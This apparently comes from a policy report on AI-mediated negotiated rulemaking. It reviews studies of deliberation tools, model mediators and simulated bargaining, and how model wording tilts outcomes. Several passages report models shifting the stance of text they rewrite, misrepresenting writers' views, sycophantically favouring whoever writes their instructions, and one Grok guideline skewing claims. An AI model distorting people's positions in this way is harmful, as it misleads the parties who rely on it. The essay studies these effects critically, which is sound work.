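Some critics think it is a mistake to build a machine for producing agreement at all. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement such a system generates. According to the summary of this argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Habermas did not think that deliberation should aim at consensus. He held that people must be open to agreement for a real discussion to take place, even if they never reach it.

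Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, develops the objection furthest. The machine always ends with a winning statement, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Participants work alone, writing twice and voting in between, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers of simply maximising average approval. That criticism fits a 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 system, which counts rankings without regard to how strongly anyone feels. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, add that such tools sideline the organisations through which people normally act together.

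The lack of argument is a practical problem for regulators as well as a philosophical one. The chemical industry had to argue for its leak-repair programme before the environmental groups accepted it. Under the Habermas Machine's procedure, those groups would have read the idea in a draft, with no engineer to question about it, and might well have rejected it as an industry trick.

A third worry is that the group agrees only on the wording. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine finds only a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions alone. He notes that DeepMind did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. In rulemaking, an empty compromise postpones the dispute. A plant's managers and its neighbours could both endorse a duty to cut emissions "as quickly as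 practicable" because the managers take it to mean ten years and the neighbours two. An inspector or a court would then have to settle the disagreement.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe the range of opinion in the group instead of expressing a single view, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay gives a template in which the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another, and suggests that such a statement could set the agenda for a later negotiation.

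This is a good answer about what a statement could contain, but it fits the experiments less well. DeepMind measured endorsement by asking participants "do you personally agree with this statement?", and trained the reward model to predict which statements each person would agree with. A draft that spells out a disagreement may well score lower than one that glosses over it. Members can demand more candour in their critiques, but the model isn't separately rewarded for it.

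In groups of five, outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', so a statement written to win endorsement need not be bland. But the 2026 essay warns that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce short texts that say little. It suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then merge these statements ten at a time, and finally merge the ten results. Anyone could inspect the text at each stage. If only one person at each table raised a particular concern, the first stage could still drop it before anyone noticed that it had come up at every table.

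Low and colleagues found a related conflict on Habermolt, which also uses the Schulze method. They compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten discussions. Two language models judged whether the agents would recognise each statement as their own and whether a policymaker could draft from it. No method came first on both measures. Ten discussions and two automated judges are thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense because every specific commitment gives somebody a reason to object.

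Zaghouani proposes changing what the system rewards. Each candidate statement would have to cover the main groups of opinion, include at least one minority criticism and carry a "tension" line naming the conflicts that remain. The selection formula would start with predicted endorsement, add points for coverage and diversity, and deduct points for leaving out important criticisms. The organisers and representatives of the participants would agree beforehand on limits to how much each factor counts. Zaghouani reports no experiment with this design.

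A regulator could try a simpler version now, because US law already lets a committee that agrees on only some issues report those agreements. The mediator would ask the model for a draft in two parts. The first would contain only commitments with a number, a date or a named duty, so that parties can't endorse the same words with different meanings in mind. The second would list each open issue with every party's position, in wording that party has approved. The parties would vote on the first part and correct the second, which would become the agenda for bargaining.

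## Helping parties with real stakes trade concessions

A list of open issues gives the parties something to bargain over, but the methods that produce good group statements are a poor guide to bargaining. Parties give up nothing by endorsing a statement, and a drafter can often win more endorsements by moving the wording towards the middle. But a deal requires concessions, and the best one may give one side everything it wants on one issue and nothing on another.

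*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) tested three language models by having them propose consensus texts to people in live chat groups. It scored each model by how closely the final text matched the participants' opening opinions in meaning. A deal in which a company wins the deadline it needs and drops its other demands would score poorly on this measure, though the company may be delighted with it.

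### Finding a trade

Suppose a factory and its neighbours disagree about an emissions rule and still have to settle when the factory must comply and whether it must publish its monitoring data. The factory gives 70 of 100 points to a late deadline and 30 to keeping the data private. The neighbours give 30 to an early deadline and 70 to public data.

| Deal | Factory | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 50 | 50 |
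| Late deadline, public data | 70 | 70 |
| Early deadline, private data | 30 | 30 |
| Late deadline, private data | 100 | 0 |
| Early deadline, public data | 0 | 100 |

Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 50 points. If the residents accept the late deadline and the factory publishes its data, each side gets 70, because the residents give 70 points to the data and the factory gives 70 to the deadline. The gain comes entirely from this difference in priorities. If both sides gave 70 points to the deadline, one side would lose a point for every point the other gained, and a mediator could only help them divide the loss.

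People often miss such trades. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of trading among several parties, attributes the weak results of people playing without AI to their cautious offers and preference for one-for-one swaps, which feel fair but limit the group's gains.

To find the trade, the mediator needs to know which issue matters more to each side, but not the exact points. It can ask both sides whether they would prefer a late deadline with public data or an early deadline with private data. Here, both would choose the first.

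The mediator also has to know whether a partial concession is worth anything. A deadline halfway between the two demands may be useless to a factory that can fit the equipment only during a planned shutdown. The issues may affect each other too. For example, published data could become evidence in a lawsuit, in which case the factory would lose more than 30 points by agreeing to publication. The mediator needs to know each side's best alternative as well, since the factory will turn down 70 points if it expects 75 from a court challenge. All this assumes that the parties describe their priorities honestly.

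Real rules involve many issues, and ten issues with three options each make 59,049 possible packages, too many to compare by hand. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that starts without knowing how the parties privately score the options and learns their preferences through repeated questions and bids. It stops at a Pareto-optimal deal, one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another.

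### Live tests of a model as mediator

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (September 2026), James Hale and Jonathan Gratch reported a live test of whether a language model can find such trades. The scenario was a dispute over a basketball jersey that the buyer had ordered for a sick nephew. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

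All 164 participants in the experiment played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. GPT-4o put 57 of its 100 points on getting a refund. The sellers set their own points, and on average they cared most about avoiding a refund (39 points) and getting the buyer's review removed (30). They were paid $3.50 and could earn a bonus of up to $3 if the deal matched their priorities, but they got no bonus if either side walked away.

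Some disputes had no mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and the rest had GPT-5. The mediator could step in after any message. The instructions listed the same reasons to intervene for people and the model, including escalation, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands and a request for help. When GPT-5 was the mediator, a smaller version of it rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and the full model wrote a message if the score was above 7.

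| | Model mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Openings used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | none |
| Seller's negative emotion, before → after | 0.24 → 0.18 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Seller's positive emotion, before → after | 0.09 → 0.14 | no significant change | no significant change |
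| Disputes that ended in a walkout | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |

The model and the human mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. The model offered specific packages, such as returning a jersey for a full refund, with both sides posting neutral updates to their reviews. Human mediators tended to say that everyone would have to give something up, without specifying what.

Whether these suggestions produced better deals is less certain. Hale and Gratch measured the room for trade in each dispute with a formula that multiplies the two sides' points issue by issue:

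room for trade = 1 − (sum of the products) / (length of one side's list of points × length of the other's)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The formula gives 0 when both sides divide their points in the same way and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. For the factory and the residents, it gives 1 − 4,200/5,800, or 0.28. The more room there was to trade, the better the model did compared with the human mediators on the two sides' combined points, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The relationship was significant for the sellers' points alone (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16).

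The evidence that the model calmed the sellers is somewhat stronger, although it relies on another model, GPT-4.1, to rate the emotion in their messages. Those ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03).

Nearly half of the disputes with the model still ended in a walkout, and the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The experiment would have needed about 340 disputes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 47 and 58 percent.

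The main weakness for a regulator is that every mediator could see both sides' points. That information is the hardest to get in a real negotiation, so the experiment shows that the model used a correct profile better than a novice did. Another problem is that GPT-4o played the buyer. One model may accept another model's suggestions more readily than an angry person would, which could explain some of the sellers' gains. The experiment also left out professional mediators. Bergen and Kraus compared their system with professionals, but only at preparing people for talks.

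In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested an AI facilitator in all-human groups. In each group, three strangers had to form a team and divide a pot of real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power and prevented an even split. About 90 percent of the groups agreed on a team.

The study compared two sets of instructions for the facilitator. The researchers wrote one for this game, and a model derived the other, a list of 53 rules, from conversations in three different tasks. With the derived rules, the facilitator spoke less and participants reported less friction across the three tasks. But 76.8 percent of groups divided the money validly, compared with 84.6 percent under the hand-written instructions. That gap may be due to chance (p = 0.11), and it may also have arisen because the derived rules omitted the requirement to divide the pot in whole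 numbers. A regulatory committee could make a similar mistake by agreeing on a package that the agency has no legal power to adopt, so the model's instructions should list the limits on the agency's power.

Every group in this study had an AI facilitator, with no comparison groups that had a human facilitator or none at all, so the study can't show whether the AI helped people agree. Liu, Kuo and colleagues cite earlier live studies in which AI facilitators rarely improved consensus, although participants liked having them.

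### Mediation among simulated parties

Most other researchers use language models to play the parties as well as the mediator, which lets them run thousands of negotiations. They report agreement rates from almost zero to 99 percent, depending largely on the instructions.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentMediation, a system used to run more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. A mediation succeeded only if every simulated party accepted the final proposal. The parties also rated their satisfaction. The same language model that played them then acted as an outside observer and judged how far they had converged and how likely they were to end up in court.

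| Instructions to the parties | Success | Satisfaction (0–100) | Consensus (0–100) | Litigation risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular strategy | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| All collaborate | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| All accommodate the others | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| One competes | 29% | 43.2 | 53.3 | 40.5 |
| All compete | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

Parties that accommodated one another nearly always agreed, but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no strategy. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", and a mediator who looked only at the success rate would miss it.

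The court's database leaves out the mediation sessions, so the researchers had legal experts reconstruct 20 sessions and compare them with the simulations. The experts had no preference on most points, but they judged that the simulated parties communicated more effectively in 50 percent of cases and the reconstructed parties in 5 percent. The simulated parties may therefore also settle more easily than real ones would.

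Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, made agreement much harder. They built up a set of 40 scenarios based on real conflicts, admitting only those in which the simulated parties had failed to agree in three runs without a mediator. Each party privately weighted the issues, and the mediator had to infer the weights from the conversation. The researchers then measured how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator removed:

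consensus gain = (consensus with mediator − consensus without) / (1 − consensus without)

If consensus is 0.40 without a mediator and 0.60 with one, the gain is 33 percent. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, achieved an average gain of 34.4 percent. The eight averaged 41.3 percent in commercial transactions, but only 25.4 percent in environmental disputes and 22.4 percent in public-policy ones. When the parties had instructions to compete, the models' gains fell by between 19 and 64 percentage points. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what a model could do as a mediator today. The gap between commercial and policy disputes is still a reason to doubt that success in commercial disputes will carry over to regulatory ones.

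A mediator can also hinder a negotiation. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated six teaching cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In one, which resembles a regulatory negotiation, four states, an environment ministry and a river authority bargain over scarce water during a drought. Across the six cases, the study compared a basic mediator, a mediator whose instructions drew on mediation theory, and no mediator.

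When the parties were told to compete, consensus rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator, 7.0 with the basic mediator and 10.7 with the theory-based one. When they were told to avoid conflict and settle the easy issues first, it rose by 17.5 points without a mediator, 14.3 with the basic one and 13.3 with the theory-based one. Consensus also often dipped just after interventions that a model had rated highly, sometimes because the mediator had revealed a hidden disagreement. A regulator therefore shouldn't judge a mediator by whether agreement rises after each message.

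The simulation closest to negotiated rulemaking has no mediator. In Andric (2026), *Diversity Without Fidelity*, a regulator and four stakeholders bargain for up to 15 turns, and the regulator decides whatever they leave unresolved. In one version they negotiate limits on trading by banks, and in another which electricity users to cut off in an emergency. Without structured notes, 1 of 315 runs ended in agreement, compared with 141 of 180 when each agent kept a short private notebook of concessions and open issues. Giving the agents a ready-made record had no effect. According to Andric, roughly a third of real negotiated rulemakings reach full consensus.

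A small change in how the agents kept notes raised the success rate of the same negotiation from almost zero to 78 percent. We can't use either figure to predict what a committee of people would do. The transcripts can also be misleading. In the electricity scenario, one model's agents softened their positions in 93 percent of runs, which looks like realistic bargaining, but all 15 runs ended without a deal.

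Direct comparisons with people give little reassurance. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 came closest to people in language and emotional expression, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet better matched people's bargaining strategy. Which model is most realistic therefore depends on what the researcher wants to imitate. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) notes that nobody has rigorously validated models' behaviour in emotionally charged disputes.

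Some simulations also exclude trades by design. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) studied how a text can gather majority support. Each simulated agent starts with its own ideal sentence on global warming. A mediator picks two coalitions, has a model write sentences that combine their views, and proposes the one closest in meaning to the average of the two, weighted toward the larger coalition. Members then vote on whether to move to it. A majority formed after 4.8 rounds on average when the model wrote ten candidates, compared with 7.5 for a single candidate and 41.8 for random sentences.

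This is useful evidence that generating several drafts helps, but the agents judge a text only by its distance from their ideal, so they can't give some issues more weight than others. The mediator also knows every agent's ideal in advance. Under these assumptions, the best outcome it can reach for the factory and the residents is the split worth 50 points each.

Agreement among simulated parties shows that a package of terms fits the preferences written for them. Such packages can give a human mediator options to try, and running two mediators on the same scenarios can reveal a bad mediator with little effort. But a simulated factory doesn't pay for its equipment, so its acceptance is no evidence that a real factory would sign.

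### What regulatory bargaining adds

These experiments leave out most of what makes a regulatory negotiation difficult.

| Feature | In the live mediation tests | In the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Several issues in one deal | Yes, in the buyer–seller dispute | Yes, in *SoCRATES*, *ProMediate* and Andric's scenarios |
| Representatives who answer to members | No | Partly: one *ProMediate* case has negotiators with internal teams |
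| Repeated dealings | No | Only as written background in *SoCRATES* |
| An agency that is both party and decision-maker | No | Yes, in Andric's scenarios |
| The threat of a lawsuit | No | Chen and colleagues only estimate its likelihood |

Bargaining over several issues is the best-tested feature, but the experiments simplify it. The buyer–seller experiment scores each issue separately and adds up the scores, whereas in a regulation the value of one clause often depends on another. For example, a late deadline is worth much less to the factory if public data lets its neighbours sue in the meantime.

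Representatives have to defend a deal to people who weren't in the room. The residents' negotiator may see that 70 points is better than 50, while members see only that the factory got the late deadline it wanted. An even split is easier to explain at a public meeting. Briman and colleagues model a small part of this problem with a rule that lets a coalition's members move only if enough of them approve. When the agents also refused any text further from their ideal than the status quo, some runs failed to finish within 10,000 rounds. A model could help a negotiator explain what the group gained in return for each concession, but none of these experiments tested whether real members would ratify a deal.

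Parties to a regulatory negotiation usually have to deal with each other again. A trade association may accept a loss on one rule to keep the agency's goodwill for the next, or reject an otherwise good deal because it would set a precedent. Strangers recruited for an hour-long study have no reason to do either, so their priorities are easier to score.

The agency's double role as negotiator and rule-writer changes what the other parties will accept. In Andric's simulation, leaving an issue to the regulator carries no penalty, so holding out may be sensible. Scripted agents that conceded as the deadline approached still reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of the bank scenario, so a deal was possible. In a real rulemaking, the agency would also compare the deal with the rule it could write alone. A mediator that finds a trade between the factory and the residents must therefore also check that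 the agency prefers it to its own rule.

An experiment could simulate the threat of a lawsuit at little expense. The organisers would tell each side its chance of winning in court and the cost of suing, let either side sue instead of signing, and pay everyone according to the result. The mediator would then have to find a package that both sides prefer to a lawsuit. A professional mediator could handle half of the disputes and a model the other half. Neither would see how many points each outcome is worth to each party.

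## How the model's wording can tilt the result

Once a mediator has found a package that both sides prefer to a lawsuit, someone has to put it into words. Two accurate versions of the same deal can help different parties, because people's judgement often changes with the wording alone, which psychologists call a framing effect.

Suppose a factory and its neighbours have agreed how quickly the factory must fix leaking equipment. A model could write the clause in either of these ways:

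- To protect nearby residents, plants must repair toxic leaks within 15 days, except that a repair that would be unsafe while the plant is running may wait until the next shutdown.
- To avoid unsafe repairs, plants may fix equipment emissions at the next shutdown, except that a repair that is safe while the plant is running must take place within 15 days.

Both versions set the same deadline for every leak and neither contains anything false, but the first helps the residents and the second helps the factory.

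| Kind of tilt | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: which true points appear | Gives residents' protection as the purpose | Gives safe repairs as the purpose |
| Order: what comes first | The duty to repair | The permission to wait |
| Terms: what things are called | "Toxic leaks" | "Equipment emissions" |
| Default: what counts as normal | Quick repair, with waiting as the exception | Waiting, with quick repair as the exception |

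The default can also matter later, if nobody can tell whether a repair would be safe. A lawyer could then read the first version as requiring the repair within 15 days and the second as letting it wait.

### How much each kind of tilt matters

A model starts selecting what to include before it drafts anything, when it summarises what people have submitted. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small, older models on summarising news interviews and product reviews. About one summary in five changed the overall tone of its source. In the interview summaries, the most common change was from negative to neutral. A mediator who reads a neutral summary of an angry submission may underestimate how hard that party will fight.

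People also select themes when they set up the software. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a test in which a model read 63 United Nations documents one at a time and produced 57 overlapping themes. The researchers merged these into nine using criteria they had written themselves, which determined the themes an official would see. Repetition can distort the selection too. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews over-represent fake ones, because fake reviews resemble one another and so look like common themes. Template letters from a campaign could distort a consultation summary in the same way.

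The reason a text gives for a rule can also matter. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) summarises a 2007 experiment by Chong and Druckman on limiting urban growth. Arguments about economic costs and open space, which 65 to 73 percent of people raised unprompted, changed opinions more than arguments about building community or voters' competence, which 18 to 22 percent raised.

Order seems to matter least. About 6 percent of Alessa and colleagues' summaries clearly favoured the beginning of the source, and the DeliberationBank tests showed no consistent pattern. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) moved a slanted summary from the middle of a search page to the top. The move slightly strengthened the summary's effect on readers' attitudes but had no detectable effect on their support for policies.

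Evidence is mixed on whether individual words sway readers. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* reports five experiments on how the word "victim" changes readers' judgement of an alleged wrong. But *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports no detectable change in conservative readers' perceptions when a model replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder ones. The paper attributes this to readers responding mainly to how an argument is built. A mediator who changes "toxic leaks" to "leaks" but leaves the rest of the clause alone may therefore remove little of the tilt.

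A model can default to supporting the position stated in the request. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues from the Swedish election without telling them to take a side. Grok mostly supported the proposition as worded on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38, whereas GPT's text was mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77. No model mostly opposed any proposition. The choice of propositions may explain part of this, but an official who asks for a paragraph on "requiring monitors at every plant" should also ask for one on "exempting small plants from monitoring".

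The parties' own phrasing can sway a model too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble. The models chose the safe option more often when the text described its outcome as lives saved than when it described the same outcome as lives lost. Extra information usually narrowed the gap, but the wording still swayed the choice in 10 of 18 combinations of model and amount of information. The paper also cites a 2026 study that found reasoning models largely insensitive to such wording, so a regulator should test the model it plans to use.

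*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* summarises the Habermas Machine's own test for slant. The test measured only how much weight the majority and minority received, so it would not detect a default that favours one side.

### What happens when a model redrafts people's opinions

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models preserve people's opinions when rewriting their words. Nine models from five families either turned written arguments into social media posts or improved existing posts. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including the minimum wage, nuclear energy and gun control. The models were instructed to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each original and its rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

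All nine models introduced a tilt on most topics, usually towards "in favour". For example, one model turned a mildly feminist post that scored 0.70 into one that scored 0.97. Some texts switched sides, and the table gives the share that did so for a small open model from Google and for the study's only proprietary model, from OpenAI.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
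|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 10.2% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Cloning | 8.4% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

If 1,000 employers wrote to oppose a higher minimum wage and GPT-5.6 Luna tidied up their submissions, about 80 of the edited submissions might support the increase at these rates.

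The true figures may be lower. The scoring software misclassified 10 to 13 percent of the human-written texts, and no people read the rewritten ones. If the software scores an upbeat tone as support, it would produce much the same pattern. Some switches are plainly real, though. One model turned a sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax into a sincere warning about Arctic ice, tagged with a call for climate action. A company would notice a reversal like that in its own submission, but it could more easily miss a smaller shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues still found the tilt after excluding every text that had switched sides.

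Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict the tilt. Models' directly expressed opinions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the tilt in their edits. The models expressed favorable opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to tilt posts against it when editing them.

### How small shifts add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when the same system edits many exchanges. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it, partly sticking to the original view and partly moving towards what others appear to think. The AI changes how those other opinions appear by pulling each one towards its own neutral point:

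opinion others see = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

With m = 0.9, the AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way. People who have moved then express their new opinions, the AI pulls those as well, and the effect compounds. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in the average opinion is a multiple of the shift from a single edit:

multiple = (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

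Here s is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original view. With m = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the final shift is 2.9 times the shift from one edit. In simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with 60 percent of them using the AI, this ratio was as high as 8.9.

Negotiators should be much harder to move than social media users, because they have a mandate to defend. With s = 0.8, the multiple falls to 0.24, so the group shifts less than a single edit would suggest. The draft has no such resistance, so if a model moves a clause a tenth of the remaining distance towards its neutral point at every revision and nobody corrects it, ten revisions take the clause 65 percent of the way. Nobody has measured whether the pull repeats like this in a negotiated text. A mediator can easily reduce the risk by having the model work from both the parties' original submissions and the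 latest draft at each revision.

### Whether writers and readers change their minds

Experiments on writing with a slanted model go back at least to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

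*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those whose software suggested phrases in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to that view than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less.

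The second experiment involved 1,097 people and included two regulatory subjects, fracking and genetically modified organisms. The researchers had recorded everyone's views weeks earlier, and found that those views again shifted towards the software's position. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers had deliberately slanted the software, so an ordinary model would probably have a smaller effect. They did not test whether the change lasted.

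Slanted text also affects people who only read it. Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results on four health issues. A summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, while those that stressed benefits did not significantly change that support.

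An experiment with only 70 participants found a much larger effect. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that people who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people who read the original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the gap to the summaries' more positive framing. The effect on negotiators should be smaller, because a trade association knows its own industry much better than a shopper knows an unfamiliar product. It could be larger on a minister who reads only the summary.

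The result closest to bargaining comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups decided how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, but one version lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred facilitated discussions, so a regulator that measured only agreement and satisfaction would have missed this shift in funding.

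A model can also misrepresent parties who use it to write their own statements. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people in the UK write about political proposals, then gave each of them an AI version to edit. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing how either was written. With AI, writers seemed more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100, more confident by 7.8 and less angry by 3.7. In a negotiation, the factory and the residents could each appear less flexible than they are, and the mediator could miss some of their anger.

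The AI versions also persuaded readers slightly more, by 1.4 points out of 100. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and disappeared where the AI had changed this little. So a company that polishes its submission using AI may gain an advantage over residents who write their own.

### Why the first draft matters

Whoever writes the first draft sets the agenda. If the draft omits a seat for workers on a plant's safety committee, the union has to spend time and goodwill to get the idea discussed. The draft also determines which changes look like concessions. In the earlier emissions example, the plant would accept a cut of up to 38 percent and the campaigners would sign for anything above 35. If the model's first draft sets the cut at 38 percent, the plant has to ask for a smaller one and the campaigners can demand something in return, whereas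 at 36 percent the campaigners have to ask for a larger cut and the plant can make the demand.

The first draft can only shift the result within that range. But each percentage point costs the plant $1 million, so an arbitrary number in the model's draft could be worth up to $3 million to one side.

Studies of writing suggest that people accept much of what a machine drafts. Röttger and colleagues' participants edited the AI text only 23 percent of the time, and most edits were minor. They had already written their own version, yet they preferred the AI's 63 percent of the time. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Reading and judging suggestions had become central to the work and left people less room to develop their own ideas, although they felt fully in control. Similarly, in the Department for Transport's evaluation,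 its tool scored much higher when reviewers started from the tool's labels.

The participants in these experiments were not negotiating, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers with more at stake may edit more. A chemical company's lawyers will go through every clause, but a residents' group with no lawyer and one evening to read the draft is more like the participants. The wording of the first draft may therefore most disadvantage the parties with the fewest resources.

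### Who writes the instructions

Models also tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, as Bergen and Kraus's interview system did at first. When a model drafts for several parties, it is most likely to please whoever wrote its instructions, usually the agency or the mediator. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* warns that facilitators could drift towards satisfying organisers instead of the group. Even one word in the instructions might tilt the draft, with "practical" favouring the factory and "protective" favouring the residents.

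Tsirtsis and colleagues found that one model's tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as they put increasingly conservative viewpoints in its instructions. They also examined a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. They ran X's published instructions on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, and collected 1,170 explanatory claims. Grok's claims were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to back a post's stance when the post opposed abortion rights.

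Most of that gap came from a single guideline instructing Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a party reading it might well have approved it. The researchers could trace the effect only because X had published the instructions.

The companies that make and run the models may also have a stake in the rule. For instance, a regulator might use a commercial model to mediate a dispute over how much electricity data centres may draw, when the model's maker owns data centres. None of these studies tested whether a model favours its maker's industry, and Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's AI Act requires makers to test for this kind of tilt or disclose it. The simplest remedy would be to choose another model,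 as one would replace a human mediator who had a financial interest in the outcome. The agency is also a party, so it shouldn't control the model's instructions alone.

### What the remedies can do

Telling people about the tilt does little to correct it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others afterwards, and neither reduced the shift in their views. Röttger and colleagues' warnings did not make people edit more. A warning can still make the model less credible. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. A union that expects a tilted mediator might therefore reject a fair draft.

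Instructions agreed by all parties would offer some protection against deliberate or careless steering, as the Grok case suggests, but less against a model's built-in tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues' models showed a tilt despite instructions to preserve meaning, and Röttger and colleagues found that a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance brought no significant improvement.

Röttger and colleagues had more success when the AI wrote several versions and separate software picked the one it predicted readers would see as most like the writer's own text. This cut the added extremity by 55 percent. But writers then preferred the AI's version to their own in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, because the text also seemed less clear and confident. A regulator would need thousands of readers' ratings to train such software for its own subject.

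Comparing drafts from several models can expose one model's quirks, such as Grok's readiness to support a proposition, but it is much less useful against a tilt that all the models share. The three models in Röttger and colleagues' study never distorted a writer's image in significantly opposite directions. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared what 11 models from five countries wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. Of the paired arguments for and against, 14.5 percent were judged uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change, and every model leaned the same way on those subjects. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the variation in what counted as neutral as the choice of model did. A regulator that works in two languages may learn more from comparing drafts in both than from buying a second model.

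With rival drafts, the mediator has the model write one version for the factory and another for the residents, then shows both to everyone. None of these studies tests this method, but the logic is sound because each party has a strong reason to look for slanted wording in its opponent's version. Rival drafts would also stop any single text from becoming the starting point. In the leak clause, the factory would notice the phrase "toxic leaks" in the residents' version, and the residents would notice that the factory's version makes waiting the norm. They could then negotiate over what to do when nobody knows whether a repair is safe, which both versions leave to a lawyer.

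## Manipulation by participants and outsiders

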